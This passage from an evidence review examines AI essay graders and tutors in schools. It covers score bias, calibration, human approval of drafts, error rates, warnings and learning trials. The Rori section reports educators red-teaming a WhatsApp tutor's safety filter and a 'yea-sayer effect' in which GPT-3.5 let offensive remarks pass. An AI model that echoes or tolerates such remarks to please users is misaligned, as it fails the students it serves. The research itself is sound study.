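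Whether an essay should lose marks for its English depends on what the essay is for. A history teacher may not care about missing articles, but an English teacher who has been teaching them might. Scoring language separately makes the choice explicit and lets a teacher use only the score for ideas. In Massachusetts state tests, an essay in grades 3 to 5 can earn up to four points for developing ideas and up to three for standard English, according to the state education department's (DESE) guide *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

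Scoring criteria separately works only if the grader judges each one independently. Huang and Wilson had three models give separate marks for six qualities, including ideas, organisation and conventions such as spelling. They then tested whether being an English learner predicted the difference between machine and human marks after accounting for the human mark. It did for most of the qualities with all three models, but it never explained more than 2.6% of the variation. Poor spelling may therefore still affect the mark for style when the two are scored separately, though the remaining effect in this study was small.

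Marked examples can also influence the grader. If every example with a top mark is in polished native English, the model may treat polish as a requirement. Including a well-argued essay by a non-native writer should help, although none of these studies tested that directly. Developers who train a grader can balance the training essays instead. Badola, Zhang and Li used language models to write extra training essays for under-represented racial and ethnic groups, and report in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that this can reduce bias. However, more training essays from a group may not be enough, as the marks of Gayed's Chinese speakers show.

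### Correcting marks afterwards

Calibration adjusts a grader's marks after comparing a sample of them with human ones. The simplest version adds the same amount to every mark. GPT-4o's marks in the ETS study were about 0.9 points too low on average, so adding 0.9 to each would correct the average but leave the score gap unchanged.

Rescaling the marks might be a better correction for that study. Dividing every mark by 0.75 would raise the overall average from 2.8 to 3.7 and the Asian American average from 3.2 to 4.3, which almost removes the gap without using anyone's ethnicity. But rescaling can't restore distinctions that the grader never made. If the grader gave a 4 to essays worth 5 and essays worth 6 alike, no formula can separate them afterwards.

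Calibration by group would add, say, 0.3 points to the mark of every non-native speaker. This would close the average gap, but a native and a non-native speaker who handed in identical essays would get different marks. The school would also have to record each student's group and decide which group a bilingual student belongs to. And a non-native speaker whose English reads like a native speaker's would get the extra points too, even though the grader may not have marked that student down.

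The law may also rule out group calibration. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That ban doesn't cover school marks, but a school that added points by ethnicity would face the same objection. Gayed adds that the difference should first be shown to be bias, because otherwise the correction makes the marks less accurate. If it is bias, changing the grader or having people mark the work seems better than group calibration.

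### Second markers and appeals

At least two people scored each of the TOEFL essays. If their marks differed by no more than a point, the final mark was the average. Otherwise, a third rater marked the essay. If a language model replaces one of the two people, this double marking catches its worst mistakes but not a small, steady bias. A score gap of −0.3 would rarely trigger a third marking, and averaging with an unbiased human's mark would only halve the gap.

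Double marking is also expensive, which is why many exams use it for only a sample. Massachusetts has people mark every grade 10 essay alongside the computer, but only 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8. In summer 2025, the computer gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed that some students' scores didn't match their essays. One essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official who re-marked it gave it 6. The state blamed a temporary technical problem, and its contractor rescored the affected essays by early August.

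The errors affected about 0.2% of the essays. A random 10% check would have included roughly 140 affected essays out of about 75,000, which would barely have changed the average agreement. A check for large individual disagreements would have been more likely to find them. In this case, a teacher who knew the student's work found them during a period set aside for districts to report problems.

Texas has used automated scoring for written answers since December 2023, and people review a quarter of the scores. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests to rescore written answers in reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Human scorers handled all the requests, and the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026.

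Computers had given 58% of the scores that the state raised, and people had given the other 42%. If computers scored about three quarters of the answers, as the review rate suggests, people's scores were raised more often than their share of the marking would predict. But people may have marked the harder answers, and schools chose which scores to challenge, so these figures don't show whether computers or people marked more accurately.

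Because of that choice, appeals don't help all students equally. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the increase to superintendents telling one another that they could and should appeal. Students in districts that hadn't heard this kept their original scores. An appeal also corrects only one mark at a time, so a small penalty on every non-native speaker could continue unless someone compares the results by group.

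The exam programs in Texas and Massachusetts learn from large numbers of human-marked essays, and Texas officials stress that theirs is not generative AI like ChatGPT. The incidents are therefore evidence about checking and appeals, not about how accurately language models mark. Such programs also need new training when the questions change. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the state had returned to human marking that year because its contractor's program had not been trained on a new set of essay questions. A prompted language model will mark an unfamiliar question immediately, but a school would still need some human marks to check its accuracy on that question.

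## Can tutors, teachers and students catch the errors that remain?

A second marker can correct a mark weeks after the exam, but a person has only seconds to catch a language-model tutor's false statement, either before the student sees it or while the student is reading it.

### A teacher behind every message

The fullest test of human approval is the LearnLM trial, which Google and Eedi ran in May and June 2025 and reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools, who answered multiple-choice mathematics questions in which each wrong option corresponded to a known misconception. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a pre-written hint when they missed the first question of a unit. The other 74 entered a chat instead, and each time the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM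 supervised by a human tutor.

Seventeen tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. When supervising, they had to revise or replace each draft until they were happy to send it as their own. LearnLM's prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer, the correct solution and an explanation of the likely misconception.

The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unedited, or 76.4% including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Pacing was the most common reason for editing, accounting for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM tended to keep questioning students who already had the right answer, and one tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone.

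| Result after a wrong answer (95% interval) | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

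Chatting with either kind of tutor clearly worked better than a hint for correcting the mistake at hand. On the next topic, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM session than after one with a human alone, but the interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. That figure may be slightly too high, because all the chats came from the same 74 students and the paper describes no adjustment for repeated sessions by one student.

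The trial shows that a teacher with LearnLM does at least about as well as a teacher alone, but it doesn't compare LearnLM alone with a teacher. A reader commenting on No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, an essay about the trial, pointed out that LearnLM's messages were revised, while the human tutors' own messages were not.

### Five errors among the edited drafts

The trial's five factual errors amount to 0.1% of all drafts. In three of them, including the highest common factor example, LearnLM apparently misreported the student's answer. One of these drafts said the student had chosen "Certain" for the chance of an event, when the student had chosen "Impossible". The fourth draft asked for three numbers where there were two. The fifth contained a stray word in Chinese characters, which is hardly a false statement.

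The 0.1% figure may understate the errors, because the paper describes no second check of the 2,691 drafts that went out unedited. The main text says that tutors went back over the edits and rewrites after the trial. The methods section mentions an audit of the full set of messages, but the only step it describes for unedited drafts is counting them. The appendix describes a review of "every modified draft", and all five errors come from drafts that a tutor had already changed during the chat. If the supervising tutor overlooked a false statement and sent the draft unedited, the error would have reached the student without being counted.

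So 0.1% is best read as a minimum error rate. Among the 926 drafts that tutors changed, the rate was 0.5%. If tutors had overlooked an error in just 1% of the unedited drafts, there would be about 27 more errors and the overall rate would be 0.9%. A second reader could have narrowed this down by checking a random sample of only 300 unedited drafts. Finding no errors in that sample would have put the error rate among all unedited drafts below about 1% with 95% confidence.

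The researchers also didn't count the human tutors' own errors, so the trial can't show whether LearnLM was more or less accurate than the people supervising it.

### What an unsupervised tutor would miss

In a supervised chat, the model drafts each message from a conversation that contains only messages a teacher has approved or corrected and the student's answers to them. If the tutor had not corrected the message about the highest common factor, the student might have started defending an answer they had never given, and the next draft would have built on the confusion.

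Such corrections were probably common within a single chat. The average session had about eight turns, and if tutors' edits had fallen at random, only about 9% of chats with eight drafts would have had no edits. Edits probably clustered in difficult conversations, so the true share is likely to be higher. Even so, the 74.4% describes drafts written after earlier supervision, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the conversations would have gone equally well without a teacher.

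Errors also add up over a year. No More Marking, an organisation that works on assessing writing, applied the trial's error rate to a student who exchanges 50 messages with a tutor in every mathematics lesson. With five lessons a week for 35 weeks, the student would meet about 12 errors. That figure is a minimum for the version of LearnLM in the trial, because the error rate is also a minimum. Google built that version on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer errors, though they might still wear out a student who wants to move on.

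### When the human writes and the model suggests

With Tutor CoPilot, a human tutor writes to the student and can press a button to get three suggested replies from a language model. The tutor can edit one, ask for others based on a different teaching strategy, or ignore them all. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested the tool from March to May 2024 with 783 tutors at an American online tutoring company, who taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in one southern school district over 4,136 sessions. About half of the tutors got the button.

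Students passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access to the tool, compared with 62% when the tutor did not. The gain was largest for students of the lowest-rated tutors, whose pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the tool more often asked students to explain their thinking and less often gave vague encouragement. Wang and colleagues found no significant gain on the year-end mathematics test, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting one because students moved between tutors with and without the tool.

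The tutors seem to have used the button in only about three sessions out of ten. This figure follows from the researchers' estimates that having access to the tool raised the pass rate by 4 percentage points, while using it in a session raised the rate by 14.

When tutors are busy, this arrangement is safer than having them approve the model's drafts, because a hurried tutor can approve a mistake with a click. Tutors using Tutor CoPilot send their own words by default, so the model's mistake gets through only if they ask for help and then pick the faulty suggestion. The main worry is that the tutors who gained most from the tool may also be the least able to recognise a false suggestion. Wang and colleagues measured learning and teaching strategies, not false statements, so their results can't show whether this is the case.

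### How closely do reviewers read?

Approval works only if the reviewer reads the draft carefully, and approval rates are poor evidence of that. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) studied 117 teachers using Tutoria, a platform that drafts comments on short written answers. The teachers sent 77.8% of 1,349 drafts unchanged, a share similar to that in the LearnLM trial. But 57 teachers never edited anything, while the most active tenth changed about two thirds of their drafts.

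The drafts came from GPT-4 and later DeepSeek-V3, and differences in their quality seem unlikely to explain such a wide range. Teachers probably differed in how fussy they were about style and how carefully they read. Many also reviewed only a few drafts, which made them more likely to edit none. Borchers and colleagues didn't check the drafts for errors, so nobody knows how many of the unedited ones needed changes.

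*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of what happens when the model is wrong. In this laboratory experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults judged whether examples of a tutor praising a student were effective. In some rounds they also saw GPT-4's verdict, sometimes with its reasons. The researchers chose the examples so that four of every 20 verdicts were wrong.

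| What participants saw | Tutors' errors when GPT-4 was wrong | Other adults' errors when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The example only | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4's verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4's verdict with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |

Seeing a wrong verdict made people more likely to be wrong, and written reasons made this worse. The tutors also took longer when they read the reasons, about 10 seconds per example compared with 6 for the verdict alone. A plausible explanation attached to a draft may therefore do little to help someone check it.

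The tutors also rejected good advice. They were right 70.3% of the time when they could see GPT-4's verdict, while GPT-4 was right 80% of the time. In a typical set of 20 examples, they corrected between one and two of the four wrong verdicts but overruled about three of the 16 right ones. A teacher should find a wrong highest common factor easier to spot than a wrong verdict on praise, because whether praise is effective is a matter of judgement. The first five verdicts were always correct, which may have encouraged trust, but the drafts of a good language-model tutor would encourage it in the same way. By the end of the LearnLM trial, one supervisor said they were disappointed when they got a session without the model's suggestions.

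Other reviewers check so thoroughly that they save no work. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants overseeing an AI grader mostly began by marking all the tests themselves and comparing the results. Some preferred to concentrate on risky cases, such as tests that received zero or full marks or narrowly failed.

Asking people to reach their own view before they see the draft might reduce both problems. Tutoria does roughly this. The teacher first labels an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the model then writes a comment to match. In the system tested in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026), teaching assistants also mark an answer before they see a draft comment. Neither study compared this order with the reverse, so its effect on missed errors is unknown.

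### What the checking costs

Having people approve model-written feedback doesn't necessarily save time. Mahinpei and colleagues followed 11 teaching assistants and 88 students in a university machine-learning course where written feedback was optional. Draft comments raised the share of answers that got feedback by 10.8 percentage points, and students rated the feedback as equally useful. But the assistants spent about 10.6 seconds longer per answer because they still had to read and edit the drafts. The extra feedback may be worth the added time, but this approach wouldn't help a department cut hours.

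The LearnLM team estimated costs in a small simulation after the trial, in which six tutors taught and six others played students. A supervised session took longer than an ordinary one (5.1 minutes against 3.9), but tutors could handle 3.5 sessions at once instead of 2.3. At a typical UK rate of £35.29 an hour, the cost per session fell from about £1.00 to £0.86. Almost all of the £0.86 was for the tutor's time, since the computing cost less than half a penny.

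During the seven-week trial, the platform automatically started about 13 sessions for each student in the chat group. At the simulated rates, supervising all of them would cost about £11 per student, while running the model without supervision would cost about 5p. A school with a tight budget will be tempted to drop the supervision.

The simulation also suggests how little time each check gets. A tutor handling 41 sessions an hour has about 87 seconds for each. With eight drafts per session, that leaves about 11 seconds per draft to read the student's message, compare it with the draft and make any changes. This is enough time to notice a wrong number in a one-line message if the tutor is looking for it, but a tutor whose attention lapses could miss it.

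Tutor CoPilot cost about $20 per tutor per year. That covers only the tool, since the tutoring company was already paying the tutors, so the corresponding cost for LearnLM is the half a penny of computing, not the full £0.86.

### Can students spot the errors themselves?

If no teacher is checking, the student is the last person who can catch an error. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners model-written feedback on 12 mathematics problems. Depending on the group, none, half or all of the feedback contained errors, and another group got no feedback. Learners who saw more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, so they noticed something was wrong. Those who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising bad feedback, which supports the worry that weaker students are most at risk.

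Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those with no feedback. They also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Herklotz and colleagues expect that a student who confidently spots a mistake may learn from it.

This is weak support for leaving errors in. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly more than those with no feedback, and a mixture of right and wrong is closer to what a real tutor produces. The tests before and after also used identical questions. The experiment did not include anything like a tutor that is wrong once in a hundred messages, which gives students much less reason to be suspicious than one that is always wrong.

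### Do warnings help?

Most chat products display a line saying that the model can make mistakes. This warning is easy to add, but there is little evidence that it works. Even after a video warning, 39.1% of the Scratch pupils still trusted their tutor to always be correct.

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief) tested a warning in autumn 2025 with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with Maddox, a cartoon fox that gave hints. At three points, some pupils saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others were told only to read Maddox's messages carefully.

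Pupils who saw the warning about Maddox's reliability asked it for more hints than the others did, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. They made about as many mistakes and took about as long. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. The experiment couldn't show whether the warning helped anyone detect errors, because the researchers had written all of Maddox's hints in advance, without a language model, and the hints contained no errors.

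An older experiment did involve wrong advice, though by accident. In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues asked 199 computer science students in Canada to answer a hard question about databases and then revise their answers with the help of a GPT-4 tutor, which often misled them (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*). The students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 points out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

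For half of the students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. Their scores fell by 0.05 points, compared with 0.14 for the rest. This is the best sign that a disclaimer can limit the harm, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.06). Bo and colleagues also produced the reminders through the system prompt, which may have changed the tutor's advice. The disclaimer did not significantly change students' trust in the tutor or their intention to use it again.

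In the most recent study, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, September 2026), 115 children and teenagers built their own chatbots. If a participant's instructions were vague, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. Middle and high school students rated their own awareness of such errors higher after the workshop. The paper doesn't report how many of the planted errors they noticed, so the higher ratings don't show that they could spot them.

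Some of the children's reasoning suggests that awareness isn't enough. Younger children set their chatbots to sound more confident than older children did, even though the workshop had taught them that a chatbot can sound sure and be wrong. One student who saw the chatbot making things up added a rule telling it to double-check its information, and thought this had "helped a lot", partly because the words "double check the information" then appeared in the chatbot's reasoning. The rule may have stopped the errors, since the software planted them only while the instructions were poor. But an ordinary chatbot can write that it has double-checked and still be wrong.

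These studies don't establish that warnings improve detection, and neither experiment found that they reduced use. One problem is that a general warning doesn't show which statement is false. Students need something to check against, and those in Bo and colleagues' study asked for this, including references to the textbook and course material. They were less keen to take responsibility, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

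No More Marking suggests that schools also need a routine for dealing with a tutor's mistakes. When a teacher makes a mistake in front of a class, two or three students usually look puzzled and one raises a hand. In a private chat, the only student present may not know enough to notice the mistake. A button that sends a questionable message to the teacher would help students who suspect a mistake, and the teacher could then warn others who had received the same explanation.

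## Do the safeguards hold in schools and universities, and do students learn more?

A button that reports doubtful messages to the teacher helps only if students use the tutor and press the button. Tutors therefore need to be studied in real use, to see whether errors and unfair treatment stay rare and whether students learn more. Most studies measure only one of these. Both matter because a tutor could make no errors and still teach nothing, or could raise a class's average while teaching a few students a false rule.

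### Eight thousand conversations on WhatsApp

Rori is a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, used mostly by middle-school students from low-income families in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. It mainly sets structured practice questions. In *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, Levonian and Henkel (2024) worked with Rori's developers to add a GPT-3.5 chat and measured how often students or the model wrote something inappropriate. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

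Before the mathematics, the tutor introduced students to the growth mindset, the belief that ability grows with practice. It then asked them to recall a time when practice had helped them and to choose a skill to work on. Each of its messages ended with a question, and the chat stopped after eight or ten turns, which left little opportunity to go off topic.

A filter checked every message from the student and from GPT-3.5. It first looked for unambiguous swear words, then used an OpenAI moderation model that scores text from 0 to 1 for categories such as harassment, sexual content and self-harm. If a student's message seemed mildly inappropriate, the system left it out of the prompt and asked the student for a more suitable message. If a message suggested something serious, such as self-harm, the system ended the chat, told the student that a person needed to look at it, and alerted the team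 by email.

Before any students used the system, 17 educators and designers red-teamed it, meaning they tried to make it misbehave. In 57 conversations they found 39 messages that the filter should have caught, and the researchers used these to set the filter's thresholds. In December 2023, 109 students tried the chat in class. The filter flagged nothing in their 252 conversations, and the researchers found nothing it had missed in a random sample of 100.

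The public version ran from 13 February to 1 May 2024, with 8,168 students and 8,755 conversations. GPT-3.5 sent more than 50,000 messages, and their highest moderation score was 0.044. Students sent 54,384 messages, and 0.31% of these scored at least 0.1. The filter flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000, and the researchers agreed that every flagged message deserved some correction. The only message it rated high-risk contained violent language but no sign of self-harm.

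In 40 conversations, a student wrote something that called for caution or correction but fell below the filter's threshold. GPT-3.5 responded suitably in 37 of them and ignored the problem or equivocated in the other three. Levonian and Henkel call this failure the "yea-sayer effect". It is close to sycophancy, except that the tutor lets offensive remarks pass instead of mathematical mistakes.

These figures are weak evidence of accuracy. A moderation model scores how offensive a text is, so an error like "3(x + 2) is 3x + 2" would score near zero and pass. Levonian and Henkel found no evidence of incorrect or harmful advice, but the checks they describe looked for objectionable content, and GPT-3.5 had few chances to get algebra wrong in a chat about practice and effort. They did not measure learning or compare the replies that different groups of students received.

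The researchers also built a feature that answers math questions, but evaluated it without students. For each question, a program found the most similar section of an open prealgebra textbook and added it to GPT-3.5's prompt. Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked answers to 51 questions from an American online forum, such as "How do I add line segments again??"

The judges preferred answers written with the textbook to those written without it when the prompt told GPT-3.5 to use the retrieved section only if it was relevant. When the prompt told it to refer to the section regardless, they liked the answers no better than those written without the textbook. Only a third of the sections the search returned were even partly relevant to the question. The judges ranked answers by preference and rated how closely each answer followed the textbook. Nobody marked the answers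 right or wrong, so the exercise can't show whether retrieval reduced factual errors.

### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland tested how an AI assistant affected grades and engagement because its provost wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which ranged from English to biology. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results for 2,379 students.

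The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used retrieval to draw on material that the instructor had selected. It answered questions directly by default, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer. The clearest comparison is between sections of the same course with and without the assistant:

| Outcome | Difference with the assistant (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
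| Final course grade | −0.37 |
| Views of course web pages | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 |
| Recorded participation in online activities | −0.90 |

Across all the courses, including those matched only with a similar course, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Homework scores did not improve either.

A fall in page views isn't necessarily bad, since a student can ask the assistant for a deadline instead of looking it up. The participation measure is more worrying because it includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than non-users to say they had asked their instructor fewer questions. But they chose to use it, so they may have differed from non-users in other ways.

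The effects are hard to explain because so few students used the assistant. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), Bartanen points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most use came from one or two science or technology courses.

This objection is serious because the effect on users would have to be very large. If the assistant lowered grades only for the 15% who used it, their grades would have to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations to produce an average fall of 0.29. That would take an average student down to about the bottom 3%. The same calculation for participation gives a fall of about six standard deviations, which isn't believable for a tool that many users opened once.

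So either the assistant affected students who never used it, or something else differed between the two groups of courses. Bartanen considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported. The assistant might have led some instructors to run their courses differently, or made students feel freer to use ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues say readers should take the wider AI environment into account. The difference could also be due to chance, because random assignment balances groups much less reliably with 30 instructors than with 2,379 students. A few strict markers, or a few instructors who set little work online, could make a noticeable difference.

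Wrong answers from the assistant are an unlikely cause, since most students never saw any of its answers. The trial also provides little evidence about tutors that give hints, because only two instructors had the tutoring mode on at the end of the term. It is better evidence that adding an assistant to a course page doesn't by itself get students to use it or learn more.

Liu and colleagues estimated that the loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university, but this estimate is open to the same doubts as the main result. The larger loss could also arise even if the assistant answered everyone equally well. Hispanic students were more likely to use the assistant than White students, and students with weaker high-school grades generally used it more than others. Groups that use a tutor more will encounter more of its errors, even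 if its error rate is the same for everyone.

### Goblins in Arizona

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, released a more encouraging study the same month. It examined Goblins, a website where students practise mathematics with an AI tutor that chats by text, speaks and draws on a virtual whiteboard. About 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Barshay reports that those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end mathematics test than similar students who solved fewer or none. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equates this to about three extra months of learning.

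The study can't show that Goblins caused the difference, because students weren't randomly assigned to use it more or less. Those who used it more may have been keener on mathematics to begin with. Their teachers may also have differed, since teachers chose which problems to assign and to whom, and some skipped Goblins altogether. A teacher who sets two problems a week on Goblins may also set more practice elsewhere. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial.

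The usage figures are more informative. Half of the students reached two problems a week, far more than the 5% or so who typically use educational software as intended. But only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common target. Barshay adds that Goblins seemed to appeal to some English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to keep interested. Liu thinks this may be because they could talk aloud with a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish and six other languages.

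Speech may engage students, but it doesn't make a tutor accurate. The talking tutor in the German Scratch lessons often failed to recognise the child's error. Data on how much students used Goblins, or on their test scores, would not show whether it made such mistakes.

### Two announcements from Cambridge

In late 2026, news from Cambridge described two separate but easily confused comparisons of AI and human mathematics tutors. The first, by Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*, was an experiment with students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college. Downes (2026) summarises it in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026) reports the results more fully in *Study: AI tutoring falls short of teachers in helping students master difficult problems*.

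The researchers randomly gave students one of three kinds of help with hard mathematics questions: Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher working one-to-one, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. The AI tutor and the teachers gave prompts but withheld answers. Students worked for two 20-minute rounds, and the researchers analysed answers from 149 students and questionnaires from 154.

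Students with a human teacher solved the most problems and reported the largest fall in difficulty between the two rounds. After the second round, students with the AI tutor reported making significantly more effort than those with a teacher. The AI tutor may have kept them trying, or its help may have been less useful and left them more to do.

At the end, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed (about 10 students), compared with 5.8% of the teacher group (about 3) and 32% of the search group (about 16). With 154 questionnaires in total, the AI and teacher groups differed by only about seven students. The groups did not differ significantly in how willing they were to take on hard problems afterwards.

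Ennion's explanation is that teachers are better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. A language-model tutor can miss these without saying anything false. Her earlier outline of the research, *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), explains the choice of measures. She thought researchers had paid much less attention to students' psychology and behaviour than to acknowledged risks such as misinformation. The experiment took place at one college. Students could get help while answering the questions, so it measured their performance during tutoring, which may differ from what they could later do alone.

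The second comparison comes from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and examining arm. Its announcement of 1 December, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026), describes AI teaching as "fast and largely accurate" but less effective than one-on-one human tuition. This is probably a separate study, since the announcement credits it to the press, while Ennion belongs to the university's Faculty of Education. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), a Tes magazine report on the research, adds that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback.

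"Largely accurate" is hard to use without an error rate and a denominator. It could describe a tutor that makes one false statement in a thousand messages or one in twenty, and it might not count missed mistakes. Still, the two halves of the finding are compatible, because a tutor can give correct mathematics and poor feedback, for example by explaining the whole method to a student who has made one slip. According to Tes, the researchers warned that evidence on AI tutors was lacking, although the British government plans to offer them to disadvantaged students.

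### More trials, but of what?

Causal research on AI in education is growing fast. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Stanford's AI Hub for Education, covers 52 papers in its November edition, up from 20 in March. All are randomized trials or other studies designed to separate a tool's effect from differences between the people who use it. The new edition adds five studies of tools for students in American schools, after the March edition included none. The reviewers warn against generalizing the findings to all American schools.

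The review's abstract describes the 52 papers by design, country and whether students or educators use the tool. It does not give the number that report error rates or results for separate groups of students, so 52 is not a count of tools whose accuracy researchers have checked. A trial can compare the test scores of students with and without a tutor even if nobody reads the tutor's replies.

Unusually, the LearnLM trial recorded both factual errors and students' later answers, although a teacher approved every message. The Turkish trial also looked at both, but the researchers counted errors in a separate test rather than in students' chats. The Scratch study counted errors in real lessons but did not test learning. None of these studies ran a counterfactual audit on the tutor that its students used. The evidence on biased feedback therefore still comes almost entirely from laboratory tests,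 and it isn't clear how much of that bias reaches students through finished products.

### Why an accurate tutor may not help

The simplest reason a safeguarded tutor may not improve learning is that students may not use it. Khan Academy says in *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* that its tutor, Khanmigo, has a "math agent" that verifies calculations in real time. This should reduce false statements, but it can't help a student who never opens the chat. In the Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would raise scores by 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the effect of having access. LA School Report (2026) describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring program, in which students were expected to spend an hour a week on the program but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

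Students have to think once they open the chat. A Khan Academy staff member told Education Week (2025) about many chats in which students just answered "I don't know" or "Bro, IDK". A tutor that withholds answers depends on the student to supply the next step, and some students would rather leave. The title of Barshay's article about the Tennessee trial summarizes the problem: *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (2026).

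A hypothetical example shows how these problems limit the value of accuracy. Suppose a student makes 100 mistakes in a term and asks the tutor about 17 of them, which is close to the rate at which the median Tennessee student turned to Khanmigo. The tutor gives a correct and relevant reply 80% of the time, and the student thinks through half of those replies and corrects the misunderstanding. The tutor then helps correct about 7 of the 100 mistakes. If its replies were always correct and relevant, and the student still thought through half of them, that number would rise to only 8 or 9.

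| Change | Misunderstandings corrected per 100 mistakes |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| Correct replies rise from 80% to 95% | 8.1 |
| The student thinks through 80% of the correct replies | 10.9 |
| The student asks about 34 mistakes | 13.6 |

Making the tutor more accurate corrects about one more misunderstanding, while doubling its use corrects about seven more. The same improvement in accuracy would correct 7.5 more if the student asked about all 100 mistakes, so accuracy becomes more valuable as use increases. The calculation leaves out the harm from false replies, which also grows with use.

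Accurate answers can also replace work that would help students learn. In Maryland, 73.8% of requests asked for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were about practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Asking for an explanation can be a good way to learn, so the 73.8% figure doesn't show that students were avoiding effort. But the assistant had few chances to find and correct mistakes in students' work, which is where a tutor's accuracy matters most. In the Turkish trial, copying did far more visible harm than GPT-4's errors did.

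The measured benefit of a tutor also depends on what students have without it, which may include worked solutions, prepared hints, a textbook and a teacher. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* (2026) compared a tutor with retrieval to conventional teaching in an introductory university marketing course and found no significant differences in performance, interest or confidence. If the course already answered most students' questions, another source of correct answers would have added little.

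Other trials found that a tutor can help when students do use it. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a trial in which 334 university students studied material for an exam and were rewarded for doing well. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it throughout did significantly better than those who first had to read without it, which counts against the idea that restricting a tutor always improves learning.

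How a course introduces the tutor may also affect students' marks. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomized experiments with an assistant for econometrics students at a Chilean university. Guidance on how to use the assistant raised students' marks, but encouragement to use it did not. Providing that guidance takes little work compared with building a better model.

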